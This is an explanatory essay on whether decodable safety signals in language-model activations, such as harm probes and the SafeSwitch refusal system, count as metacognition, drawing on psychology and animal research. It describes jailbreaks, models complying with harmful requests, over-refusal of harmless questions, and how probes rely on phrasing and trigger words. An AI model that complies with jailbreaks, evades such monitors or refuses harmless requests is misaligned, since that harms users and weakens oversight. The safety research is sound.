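# Do decodable safety signals in a language model's activations amount to metacognition?

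## What is a decodable safety signal, and who calls it self-assessment?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by predicting what comes next. Developers train it to do this on an enormous amount of writing, then train it further to answer people helpfully and refuse requests for things like poison recipes. This further training is unreliable, and a model that refuses a blunt request will often comply if someone rewords it, adds an appeal to authority or presents it as role-play. A prompt designed to get past refusals in this way is called a jailbreak.

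Researchers can train a small classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the numbers a language model computes while it processes them. The classifier often labels a harmful request correctly even when a jailbreak works and the model complies. The information it uses is called a decodable safety signal. "Decodable" means only that someone with access to the model's internals can recover the label from them. Engineers like to use these signals as alarms because the model computes the numbers anyway, so checking them takes little extra computation. Some researchers also describe the signals as the model assessing itself or reflecting. Psychologists call a system's assessment of its own processing metacognitive monitoring, as when a student hands in an exam suspecting that one of the answers is wrong.

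### From text to activations

Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a freely downloadable model from Meta that many of these experiments use, has 32. Each layer revises the list at every token, using information from the tokens before it. The list at a given layer and token is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 entries, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. After the last layer, a block of weights called the language-model head turns the last token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

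A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so no activation can reflect the whole request until the request ends. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, therefore take readings at two places, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the fixed formatting that follows every instruction and opens the model's turn. The model computes the first word of its reply from that last formatting token, so a classifier trained there may detect the model's upcoming refusal rather than anything about harm.

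### Training and testing a linear probe

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. A toy activation with two entries might be h = (1.5, 0.5), with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. Then w·h is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, adding b gives 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, which is the probe's estimate of the probability that the request is harmful. The calculation is the same for Llama-3.1-8B, except that the sum has 4,096 terms instead of two. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, which is the harm signal when the label is harmfulness. The further an activation lies along this direction,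 the higher the score.

The weights come from labelled examples. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, for example, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) run 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts through a model and store the activations from every layer. For each layer they find the direction that best separates the two groups, then score 100 new prompts along it and compute the AUROC, which is the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). They keep the layer with the highest AUROC, fit w and b on its activations, and test the probe on prompts not used in any earlier step. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that were unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe prompts that were flagged). On Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller relative of the model above, F1 was 0.99 for prompts about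 finance but only 0.74 for implicit hate speech, which rarely depends on telltale words.

The experimenter decides which prompts are labelled harmful. A probe trained on those labels finds whatever in the activations correlates with them, which may be harm or something more mundane. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each kind of harm from employment scams to weapons. Average accuracy was 0.90 on held-out prompts from the same collection, but fell to 0.65 when they switched to a different set of harmful prompts and used school maths problems as the harmless ones. They also ranked the highest-scoring words for each probe. For the weapons probe at layer 16, "terrorism" was in the top ten, but "the" and "Halifax" ranked higher.

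### Steering

A probe can show that a model's activations contain certain information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers use steering. They add a chosen vector to the activations, or subtract it, while the model runs and see how the behaviour changes. When Shah and colleagues steered Llama's activations away from the main direction shared by their 55 probes, the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, fell from 94% to 50%.

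Some experiments under this name don't test the model's behaviour. Ermellino and colleagues also subtract their probe's direction, but they feed the altered activation back into the same probe and count how often its output changes from unsafe to safe. It nearly always does, while subtracting a random direction has almost no effect, and they conclude that the direction is causally involved in the model's decisions. But the arithmetic of the probe guarantees this result, which would be the same if the model didn't use the direction at all. Subtracting α units of the probe's own direction lowers w·h + b by α times the length of w. In the toy example that length is √5, or about 2.24, so subtracting one unit takes the total from 1.5 to −0.74 and the probability from 0.82 to 0.32. A random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to w, so subtracting it barely changes the total.

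### SafeSwitch

*SafeSwitch*, by Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), makes the most ambitious case for calling a safety signal self-assessment. In the first version, posted in February 2025 as *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, Han and colleagues compare language models to humans, who form a thought before they voice it and can use slow, reflective "System 2" thinking to hold back what they should not say. They conclude that models "possess a similar capacity for internal assessment and regulation".

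Han and colleagues first gave Llama-3.1-8B a mixture of requests and sorted the outcomes into three groups: safe requests, unsafe requests the model refused, and unsafe requests it complied with. They then reduced the activations at several depths to two dimensions, keeping as much of the variation as possible, and drew one boundary between safe and unsafe requests and another between refused and complied-with ones. The groups overlap in the early layers. In deeper layers they separate, and the two boundaries are nearly at right angles. Han and colleagues infer that recognizing an unsafe request and deciding to refuse it are largely independent processes. A two-dimensional plot of a 4,096-dimensional space is weak evidence for this, and they present it as a preliminary step.

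The picture suggested a two-stage score. A harmful reply needs an unsafe request and a model that goes along with it, so they trained one classifier (they say "prober") for each condition and multiplied the results:

p(harmful reply) = p(request is unsafe) × p(model complies)

Suppose the first prober gives 0.95. If the second gives 0.2, the product is 0.19 and no intervention is needed, because the model will probably refuse on its own. If the second gives 0.8, the product is 0.76 and an unsafe response is likely.

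The training data came from SORRY-Bench, a collection covering 45 kinds of unsafe request. GPT-4 wrote a harmless version of each unsafe prompt with the same sentence structure. For example, a question about which household cleaners could poison a neighbour's dog became one about which desserts to serve at a friend's party. This removes style as a cue but leaves vocabulary, since the harmless version no longer contains the word "poison".

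Before the model had written anything, the probers reached F1 scores above 85% using activations from the last few layers. After three tokens of the reply, the two-stage score passed 90% for Llama and 87% for the three other models that Han and colleagues tested. The gain came entirely from the compliance side, which is unsurprising because three tokens are about enough for a reply to begin "I can't". The prober for unsafe requests got worse as the reply went on. Han and colleagues explain that harmfulness depends only on the input, so reply tokens add noise, but this explanation fits poorly with calling the signal a self-assessment.

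These probers are small neural networks with a hidden layer of 64 units between the activation and the output, so they are not strictly linear probes. The difference matters little here because a linear classifier does almost as well. When Han and colleagues compared designs for a prober that predicts harmful replies in one step, a linear classifier with no hidden layer scored 84.20, compared with 85.44 for the 64-unit design.

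In the last step, the two-stage score determines whether the model uses its ordinary language-model head or a "refusal head", which Han and colleagues trained on refusals with explanations written by GPT-4. Their software switches to the refusal head when the score exceeds 0.5. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model complied with on two benchmarks.

| Model | SORRY-Bench, original | SORRY-Bench, SafeSwitch | TrustLLM, original | TrustLLM, SafeSwitch |
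|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 6.6 | 19.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 | 11.1 | 28.1 | 9.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8 | 9.0 | 36.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9 | 7.6 | 37.1 | 12.6 |

That is a cut of 85 to 91% on SORRY-Bench and 61 to 74% on TrustLLM, so the headline figure of about 80% is a fair average. The probers determine when the refusal head is on. With the head permanently on, Llama complied with even fewer harmful requests (2.3% on SORRY-Bench), but its score on harmless requests that sound dangerous dropped from 73.5 to 36.5. With SafeSwitch, that score dropped only to 62.5, and accuracy on trivia questions did not change. Some of the gain depends on the refusal head having been trained on prompts from both benchmarks. A head trained on TrustLLM alone reduced Llama's compliance on SORRY-Bench to 29.6%, about half the original rate.

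As engineering this is a good result. As evidence for "internal assessment and regulation" it is uneven, and the regulation half is in the worse shape. Han and colleagues built the probers, chose the threshold and trained the refusal head. Take those parts away and what remains is the original Llama, with the same signal in its activations, complying with 58% of the harmful requests. The assessment half has more going for it, mainly because of the compliance prober. Whether a request is unsafe is a fact about the request, but whether Llama will comply is a fact about Llama, and activations partly predict it before the reply starts. (Somebody who had watched Llama answer a few thousand prompts might learn to guess it from the text as well.)

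Han and colleagues revised the paper four times, the last time in September 2025. In the abstract they published that November, the models only "perform internal assessments about safety". The abstract now attributes the regulation to SafeSwitch, which is what the experiments support. But it also ends with a new sentence crediting language models with a "capacity for self-awareness and reflection regarding safety". The claim about regulation is therefore weaker than in the first version and the claim about assessment is stronger, although the figures in the main results table are the same.

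### Others who use the vocabulary

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) pose the popular version of the question in *Safety Beyond the Interface*: "does the model already know when the content is harmful?" They train a six-layer network on Llama-3.1-8B's final activations and report F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three collections of prompts. The 99% covers only plain requests, because they excluded that collection's jailbreak prompts. They also conclude that safety information is linearly separable in the activations, but the success of a six-layer nonlinear network doesn't establish this. Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, report up to 99% accuracy before generation and find that the signal persists when models comply. Their title refers to "cognition", but they describe the finding more cautiously, as features correlated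 with harmful prompting.

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) use the psychological term "metacognition". They name six "functional metacognitive states", including perceived risk and self-assessed capability, and induce each one by adding a sentence to a question. For perceived risk, they give the model a maths problem with either a warning that the task is safety-critical or an assurance that nothing is at stake. Linear probes can distinguish the two conditions, with perfect accuracy in the larger Qwen models. In one of these models, the perceived-risk probe was already 95% accurate at the first layer, where the model has done almost nothing beyond taking in the words, so the probe could simply be detecting which sentence the prompt contained.

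Outside the safety literature, *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) introduces a "self-awareness mechanism" named Gnosis. It is a small decoder, attached to a finished model, that uses the model's internals to estimate whether the model's answer is correct. The correctness of one's own answer is at least the right sort of target for self-assessment, but here too the assessor is an added part. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), which presents a benchmark modelled on psychological theory, complains that research on language models "borrows cognitive science terminology loosely".

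### Four claims in one sentence

Much of the looseness comes from the sentence "the model knows this is harmful", which can assert any of four things.

Calling a safety signal decodable may mean that an experimenter can recover the safety label from the model's activations. This claim is modest, and the evidence for it is strong. Ermellino and colleagues recovered safety labels from BERT with an F1 of about 0.95 on the finance prompts. BERT is an older model that encodes text and never writes a reply, so it has no requests to refuse or conduct to assess.

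A "safety signal" may mean information that the model uses, so that changing the signal changes what the model does. But information can be present in the activations without having this effect. Li and colleagues could decode almost perfectly whether a prompt asked for an explanation suited to a researcher or to a small child, yet steering the model along the decoded direction had almost no effect on the output.

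"Self-assessment" may also mean that the information is about the model itself. "This request is harmful" is a first-order judgement, meaning one about the world. "I am about to comply" and "I have probably misjudged this request" are about the model, and a probe trained on harm labels is not designed to detect either.

The most demanding reading is that the signal monitors the model's judgements, distinguishing sound ones from mistaken ones in time for the model to act on the difference. SafeSwitch's probers, for example, wrongly flagged the question "How do I kill a mosquito in my room?" and missed an unsafe request that followed two innocent ones in a list. A monitoring signal would have to distinguish these errors from correct verdicts, marking both the false alarm and the miss as doubtful.

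Each of these claims needs its own evidence. The questions below address them in turn, starting with what psychologists require before calling something metacognition.

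## What does psychology require before it calls something metacognition?

The developmental psychologist John Flavell popularized the word "metacognition" in a 1979 article. The article opens with an experiment in which children studied a set of items until they felt sure they could recall all of them. The older children were usually right when they said they were ready, while the younger ones were usually wrong. The younger children misjudged what they had learned, which is a different problem from learning too little.

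Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens set out the standard framework for metacognition in 1990. In it, a mind works at two levels. The object level does a task, such as memorizing a list, and the meta level tracks how the task is going and adjusts it. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta level, and control is the flow of instructions back down.

Suppose a student learning German studies the pair "Löffel" and "spoon", then rates how likely she is to remember it tomorrow. Psychologists call this rating a judgement of learning. She is monitoring her learning when she makes the rating, and controlling it if she restudies the pair because the rating was low. Beran and Friedlein note in *Monkey Judgments of Memory* that such ratings predict later recall better when the student waits a short while before giving them. Straight after studying, the pair is still in her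 mind, so it feels better learned than it is.

Suppose a student studies 20 word pairs and gives herself an 80% chance of recalling each of ten pairs and a 30% chance for each of the other ten. The next day she recalls eight of the first ten and three of the rest. Her ratings distinguish the pairs she is likely to remember from those she is likely to forget, and they also match how often she remembers. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of language model research by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), calls the first property metacognitive sensitivity and the second calibration. A classmate who rates every pair at 55% and recalls 11 of the 20 is well calibrated, but his ratings don't help him decide what to study again. Another classmate who also recalls 11, but rates the pairs she knows better at 99% and the rest at 70%, is sensitive but overconfident.

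Either monitoring or control can also occur without the other. A student may know that she hasn't learned her words and go to bed anyway, or she may go over every word again without knowing which ones need it. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* tests for this by asking 20 language models, after each answer, whether to keep it or withdraw it. DeepSeek R1 withdrew at least 91% of its answers on each of five tasks, although all its answers on four of them were right. Five other models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. The benchmark's report describes their behaviour as consistent with monitoring without control, but it is just as consistent with no monitoring. A behavioural test can't detect a signal that doesn't affect behaviour, which is one reason to examine a model's activations.

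### Why psychologists distrust self-knowledge

People are often wrong about what goes on in their own minds. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one furthest to the right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them when the experimenters suggested it. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means making up a plausible reason without noticing.

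Asher Koriat argued in 1997 that judgements of learning are also less direct than they feel. A student can't observe the strength of a memory directly, so she relies on cues, such as how familiar a word seems or how easily it comes to mind. These cues usually predict remembering, but they mislead her when they don't. Monkeys make the same kind of mistake. Beran and Friedlein describe an experiment by Ferrigno and colleagues in which rhesus monkeys bet more on their memory for images that were easier to perceive, although these images were no easier to remember.

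Some cues are also available to other people. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), the psychologist Robert Hampton compares two questions one might ask a psychology professor. If asked whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, she has to search her memory, and only she can see the result. If asked whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, she can say yes because she is an expert and six-year-olds ask easy questions. The person asking could have predicted her answer about as well. Hampton calls the result of the memory search private information and her expertise public information. A correct judgement about oneself is weak evidence of self-monitoring until someone has checked how well an outsider could make the same judgement from public information alone.

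### The animal debate

Animals can't describe their mental states, so researchers need a behaviour that can stand in for a report. Hampton requires that the animal performs a task researchers can score, that its performance varies, and that it makes some further response, such as skipping a question, that correlates with success or failure.

A bottlenose dolphin was the first to meet these requirements, in an experiment that J. David Smith and colleagues published in 1995. It learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with an easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed it for low tones but pressed it more often as the tone approached 2,100 Hz, where the task was hardest. In 2003 Smith, Shields and Washburn reviewed this and similar experiments, including some in which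 monkeys judged how densely dots filled a screen. They proposed that the animals were responding to a feeling of uncertainty.

Hampton lists some explanations that don't require the dolphin to assess its own judgement. The dolphin may have learned that tones in a certain range seldom earn a reward. It also wavered on hard trials, so it may have learned to press the third paddle whenever it wavered. Or, since all three paddles were available at once, it may have pressed the third because neither of the others attracted it much.

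Hampton tried to exclude them in his own experiment, published in 2001. Two rhesus monkeys saw an image and had to pick it out from a set after a delay. On some trials, after the delay but before the test images appeared, the monkey could take the test or decline it. A correct answer earned a favourite food, while declining always earned a less attractive one. On other trials, the monkey had to take the test.

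The trials without a choice make the experiment informative. Suppose a monkey remembers the image 60% of the time and otherwise guesses among four. When it has to take the test, it will score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%. On the tests it accepts, it will also score 70% if it declines at random, but 100% if it declines exactly when it has forgotten. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they accepted than on tests they had to take. They also declined more often after longer delays, and nearly always declined when he had shown them no image. One monkey met his criteria in every condition and the other in all but one.

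The images were new every day, so the monkeys couldn't have learned which ones to avoid. They also chose before seeing the test, so they couldn't have relied on hesitation or competition between possible answers. Hampton tentatively concludes that introspection is the most likely explanation, but allows that the monkeys may have recognized an inattentive state from a cue such as their posture. Later experiments confirmed the main findings. A 2024 review, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describes the evidence that rhesus monkeys can monitor some of their memories as strong, and Hampton (2019) writes that some monkey metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private states.

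The philosopher Peter Carruthers objected in 2008 that results like these don't require thoughts about thoughts. Beliefs about the world vary in strength, and a monkey can act on them directly. Say the favourite food is worth 10 to the monkey and the certain food is worth 5. If its belief that it saw image A has a strength of 0.8, the test is worth 8 and the monkey takes it. If the belief has faded to 0.4, the test is worth 4 and the monkey declines, without needing a second belief that the first one is weak.

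This objection is harder to test than the ones about learned associations. The philosopher Gary Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, accepts that associations explain the early experiments but not the later ones, in which the animals couldn't find out which of their responses had earned a reward. The later experiments count against an explanation based on rewards for particular tones, but the monkey Carruthers describes doesn't need a history of such rewards.

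Brain recordings added a different kind of evidence. In 2008 Adam Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to sort mixtures of two smells, which was harder when the mix was closer to even. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, many neurons fired at rates that closely matched a mathematical model's predictions of confidence in each choice. Learned associations between smells and rewards could not easily explain the match. When the researchers delayed the reward, the rats were willing to wait longer if the model predicted higher confidence.

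Other researchers have silenced such neurons. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, describe an experiment in which Komura and colleagues used a drug to silence neurons in the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, in monkeys. The monkeys then declined more trials but were no worse at the task. Experiments on the orbitofrontal cortex of rodents gave similar results.

So some animal brains contain a confidence signal, and the animal's behaviour depends on it. Carruthers could accept this. A 2012 review, *Metacognition*, summarizes a model by Kepecs and Zachary Mainen that equates confidence with the evidence supporting one choice over another, which the brain already needs to make the choice.

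### First-order and second-order models of confidence

Fleming and Daw put the disagreement into mathematics. Imagine a screen of dots that drift either left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). The observer's brain produces a noisy sample X, drawn from a bell curve centred on d with standard deviation σ, and the observer answers "right" if X is above zero. In a first-order model, confidence comes from the same sample. If both directions are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

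P(right | X) = sigmoid(2X / σ²)

with the same sigmoid function as in a linear probe. For σ = 1 and X = 0.5, the observer answers "right" with a confidence of sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. For X = −0.5, the answer is "left" and the confidence is again 0.73.

No value of X can bring this confidence below 0.5, because any sample that favoured "left" would have led the observer to answer "left". A first-order observer can therefore be unsure, but it can never believe that it has just made a mistake. People often know immediately that they have made one, for instance when they hit the wrong key.

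Further evidence can make up for this. Suppose the observer answers "right" on a sample of 0.5 and then receives a second, independent sample of −1.5. The sum is −1, which gives a confidence of sigmoid(−2), or 0.12, so the observer now thinks the answer was probably wrong. Fleming and Daw call this a postdecisional model, and all of the evidence it uses is still about the dots.

In their second-order model, the observer computes confidence from a separate sample, X_conf, and has no direct access to the sample that produced the decision. It combines X_conf with the answer it gave and its beliefs about how reliable its answers are, much as it would judge someone else's answer. Suppose both samples have σ = 1 and independent noise, so that the observer is right about 84% of the time. If X_conf is 0, it carries no information about the dots, and confidence equals the observer's usual accuracy,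 0.84. If X_conf is −1.5 and the answer was "right", confidence falls to 0.21. The more correlated the noise in the two samples is, the fewer errors the observer can detect. If the samples are identical, the model reduces to the first-order one.

Much of the evidence cited for metacognition fits all three models. In each, a stronger stimulus raises confidence in right answers and lowers it in wrong ones. The simple first-order model cannot explain error detection, but a postdecisional one can. Only the second-order model predicts that giving an answer will itself affect confidence. Fleming and Daw cite an anagram experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues that fits this prediction. People's confidence ratings separated their right answers from their wrong ones better when they gave the rating after deciding rather than before.

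Some human judgements about the self fail this kind of test. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* (2022) examines people's ratings of how much control they had over an action. The ratings changed with sensory noise, as metacognitive judgements should, but both a first-order and a second-order model could produce this effect. Comparing the two models did not support a metacognitive explanation.

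A linear probe for harm resembles the first-order model. An activation near the probe's boundary gives an uncertain verdict, but an activation's position relative to the boundary can never indicate that the verdict is probably wrong.

### Three accounts of monitoring

Researchers disagree about which of these processes count as metacognition. Some hold that monitoring requires metarepresentation, a state that represents another of the system's own states. A state that marked a verdict of harmfulness as a guess would qualify, but the verdict itself would not. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applies this demanding standard to language models.

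Singh and colleagues argue that a state can vary with another state without being about it. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grows beyond a certain size. If steering makes activations larger, the rule may be very accurate, but it detects only size. They also point out that a model uses its own activations when it decides whether a text is positive or negative, and nobody calls that introspection. They are looking for something closer to what programmers call reflection. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

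In his 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind*, Carruthers defends a second account, that people learn about their own thoughts by the same kind of inference they use on other people. A reader who has gone over the same page three times may conclude that she doesn't understand it, and a friend watching her could conclude the same. This account would explain why the stocking shoppers gave the sort of reasons an onlooker might have suggested. It also resembles the second-order model, which Fleming and Daw describe as equivalent to inferring how well another person has performed. The inference still ends in a thought about one's own mind, which Carruthers finds missing from the animal experiments.

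The philosopher Joëlle Proust drops that requirement in *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013). In her account, an animal can evaluate its own performance without representing any mental state. Working on a problem produces feelings of ease or difficulty, and these are enough for metacognition if they predict success and guide what the animal does next. Hampton's monkeys could therefore be metacognitive without a concept of memory.

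Comstock also makes consciousness part of the definition of metacognition, but many researchers now use the word for unconscious processes as well. None of the criteria below depends on consciousness, so meeting them all would not settle whether a language model is conscious.

### The working criteria

The first criterion is that the signal must be about the system's own processing. Without this requirement, we could mistake information about the outside world for self-assessment, as we would if the dolphin had only learned to avoid a range of tones.

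The signal must also be able to vary independently of first-order performance. Comstock illustrates this with two people who sort dense screens from sparse ones. Sherry gets more of them right (greater type-1 sensitivity), but Shirley is better at judging which of her own answers are right (greater type-2 sensitivity). Psychologists have developed measures that separate the two abilities, because it is easy to mistake skill at the task for self-knowledge. Fleming and Daw describe a similar separation in patients with damage near the front of the prefrontal cortex, who performed normally on a visual task but whose confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

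Next, the system must use the signal to control what it does. Kepecs's electrodes could have picked up a confidence signal in a rat's brain even if the signal had no effect on the rat's behavior. The evidence that rats use such a signal comes from how long they waited and from later experiments that silenced neurons. Without this criterion, researchers could mistake a signal they can read with an electrode or a probe for one the system uses.

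The last of the four criteria is calibration, which guards against treating a score as a probability. A signal may rank answers correctly from most to least reliable and still put 99% on answers that are right 80% of the time. Calibration is the weakest of the four as a test of whether monitoring exists, because it reflects how good the monitoring is more than whether there is any. The overconfident student in the example above is still monitoring her learning, and Fleming and Daw can make their second-order observer over- or underconfident just by giving it slightly wrong beliefs about how noisy its samples are.

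Singh and colleagues propose two further conditions. One is privileged access, which means that the system's report must depend on features of its internal state that nobody could recover from the input alone. This applies Hampton's distinction between private and public information to a machine. The condition needs care with a language model, because anyone who has the text and the model's weights can compute its activations. Singh and colleagues cite a stricter version by Song and colleagues (2025), who ask whether the model's report is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A simple related check is an input-only baseline, which is a predictor that sees the text or its raw word embeddings but none of the model's later computation.

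Privileged access is not enough for metacognition. A model might predict its own answer to a question by working out the answer internally and reporting it. Someone who has only the question can't do this, so the model has privileged access, but its computation is entirely about the question and not about itself. Singh and colleagues therefore also require second-order computation, meaning that a metarepresentation must produce the report. (They use "second-order" to describe what a state is about, while Fleming and Daw use it to describe how an observer calculates confidence.) This condition rules out the size detector that prints a sentence about altered activations.

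Singh and colleagues admit they have no direct test for second-order computation. They would consider the evidence stronger if a signal for abnormal processing responded to many kinds of abnormality and later steps used it for hedging or control. Researchers should also be able to separate the signal from its trigger, for example by making activations large without steering and checking whether the model still reports an intervention.

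The three accounts treat these criteria roughly as follows.

| Criterion | Metarepresentation | Inference, as with other minds | Evaluation without metarepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns the system's own processing | Required | Required | Required |
| Comes apart from first-order performance | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |
| Used in control | Supporting evidence | Supporting evidence | Required |
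| Calibrated | Measure of quality | Measure of quality | Needed roughly, to guide action |
| Privileged access | Required | Not required | Expected, since the feelings come from doing the task |
| Second-order computation | Required | Required, but with no special channel | Not required |

The three accounts give different results for language models. If a model predicts whether it will refuse a request by reasoning about what models of its kind usually do, this could count as self-knowledge on Carruthers's account. It would fail Singh and colleagues' test, because an outsider could reason the same way. If an internal signal makes a model check its work whenever it is likely to misjudge a request, without representing the judgement as such, this could count as metacognition on Proust's account but not on the other two. A signal that concerns only the request does not qualify on any of the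 three.

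## Is the signal about the model or about the text it is reading?

Researchers can train a harm probe to predict whether the request is harmful, whether the model's reply will be harmful, or whether the model has misjudged the request. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the first two differ. A user asks Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and Llama refuses. A probe trained on the harmfulness of requests correctly scored this prompt at 0.998, and a probe trained on the harmfulness of Llama's replies correctly scored it at 0.069.

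The table adds three invented cases and the label that a probe for mistaken judgements would need.

| Case | Request harmful? | Reply harmful? | Judgement mistaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to depict domestic violence | Yes | No | No |
| The model takes a question about killing a mosquito for a threat and refuses | No | No | Yes |
| The model takes a jailbreak for an innocent question and answers it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
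| The model recognizes a jailbreak as harmful and answers it anyway | Yes | Yes | No |

If a different model reads the same prompts, the labels for the requests stay the same, because a request for a poison recipe is harmful whoever reads it. The other two columns may change, since another model may refuse different things and make different mistakes. So only those two columns describe the model. Harmfulness is a property of the request, just as being favourable is a property of a film review. Khatri and colleagues trained their probes on labels of this kind, whereas SafeSwitch's compliance prober predicts something about Llama.

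### Tracking something without being about it

Even a probe with the right label may pick up a signal that isn't about the model. Singh and colleagues use a bimetallic strip to illustrate this difficulty. The strip is made of two bonded metals, and it bends when warmed because one expands more than the other. In an old-fashioned thermostat, the strip closes a circuit when the room gets cold, which turns on the heating. The strip's shape covaries with the temperature, but it may not represent the temperature.

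The philosopher William Ramsey argued in 2007 that calling a state a representation should explain something that calling it a reliable link in a causal chain does not. He called this the job description challenge. For the strip, the causal explanation seems to be enough. It bends when warm, and bending opens the circuit.

The thermostat comparison also applies to probes that predict a model's replies. The shape of the strip predicts what the heating will do better than a weather forecast would, because the strip is the switch. That doesn't mean the strip is assessing the boiler. Similarly, Llama computes its reply from its activations, so some of them are bound to predict the reply. An activation that leads to a refusal may be more like a decision to refuse than an assessment of what Llama is likely to do.

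One reply to Ramsey's challenge is to look at what a state is for. Singh and colleagues cite several philosophers who do this. For Fred Dretske, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan looks at the part of the system that uses the state and asks what must be true for that part to do its job. Nicholas Shea asks which relations to the world the system exploits to carry out its tasks. These accounts allow for error, which covariation alone does not. An engineer installed the strip to respond to the room's temperature, so if someone holds a candle under it, it misrepresents that temperature.

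Suppose safety training has shaped a pattern of activations that later layers use to produce a refusal. The pattern serves its function when it occurs for harmful requests and not for harmless ones. On a functional account, it therefore represents the request as harmful, which decodability alone could not establish. But this is still a first-order judgement about the request. To represent "I have probably misjudged this", a state would need a different function, such as making the model reread the request or hedge its answer.

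### How far do the words alone get?

A model computes its activations from the input text. If a label depends only on the request, the activations can't contain any information about the label that the text lacks. They can at most make that information easier to extract, and comparing a probe on the activations with an input-only baseline shows how much easier.

On the usual tests, classifiers trained on a model's activations barely outperform classifiers that only count words in the prompt. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of seven models, using one collection of malicious prompts and one of harmless prompts each time. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two collections. Naive Bayes, which only counts how often words and short phrases occur in each class, scored between 84% and 100%, and usually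 above 95%.

The activation probes were far less accurate on prompt sets they had not been trained on. Wang and colleagues trained them on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, and one of two malicious sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on two new harmful sets, HarmBench and AdvBench, and by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a new harmless set.

Accuracy depends on where a probe draws its boundary, so a probe could fail in this way and still score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones. There is little sign of that in the worst cases. After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B flagged 7.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 5.8% of the harmless ones in Dolly, while the probe for Gemma-3-27B flagged none of HarmBench and about 10% of Dolly. Grammar may partly explain these failures. ForbiddenQuestions consists largely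 of questions and Alpaca largely of instructions, so a probe can tell them apart without detecting harm. Such a probe would tend to miss the harmful prompts in AdvBench, most of which are instructions.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of phrasing more directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca flagged 79% of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench. When GPT-4o reworded these to remove the malicious prompts' structure, the probe flagged only 4%. Vocabulary also affected the results, as probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

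Wang and colleagues conclude that such probes learn phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. This is convincing for the probes they trained, but the activations could still contain information about harm, because nothing in the training data discouraged the probes from relying on phrasing. In SafeSwitch, Han and colleagues discouraged this by pairing each unsafe prompt with a harmless one of the same structure. Wang and colleagues also tested naive Bayes, which uses word counts, only on familiar collections, so their comparison doesn't show how well it would work on new ones.

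In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li and colleagues trained activation probes and a classifier based on word frequencies to detect harmful requests. They froze both and tested them on prompts from another source with its own labels. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886, while the word-based classifier reached 0.607. So the model's computation makes harmful requests easier to detect, at least compared with counting words.

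A stronger text classifier can close most of the gap with the probes. In an earlier round of experiments, ShieldGemma, a nine-billion-parameter model that Google trained to flag unsafe text, scored within 0.018 of the probes at recognizing harmful requests. Li and colleagues picked the best probes and the best text classifier after seeing the scores, so the exact gap means little. Still, we would expect a small gap if the harm signal is part of how a model represents the meaning of the text.

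### Predicting the reply

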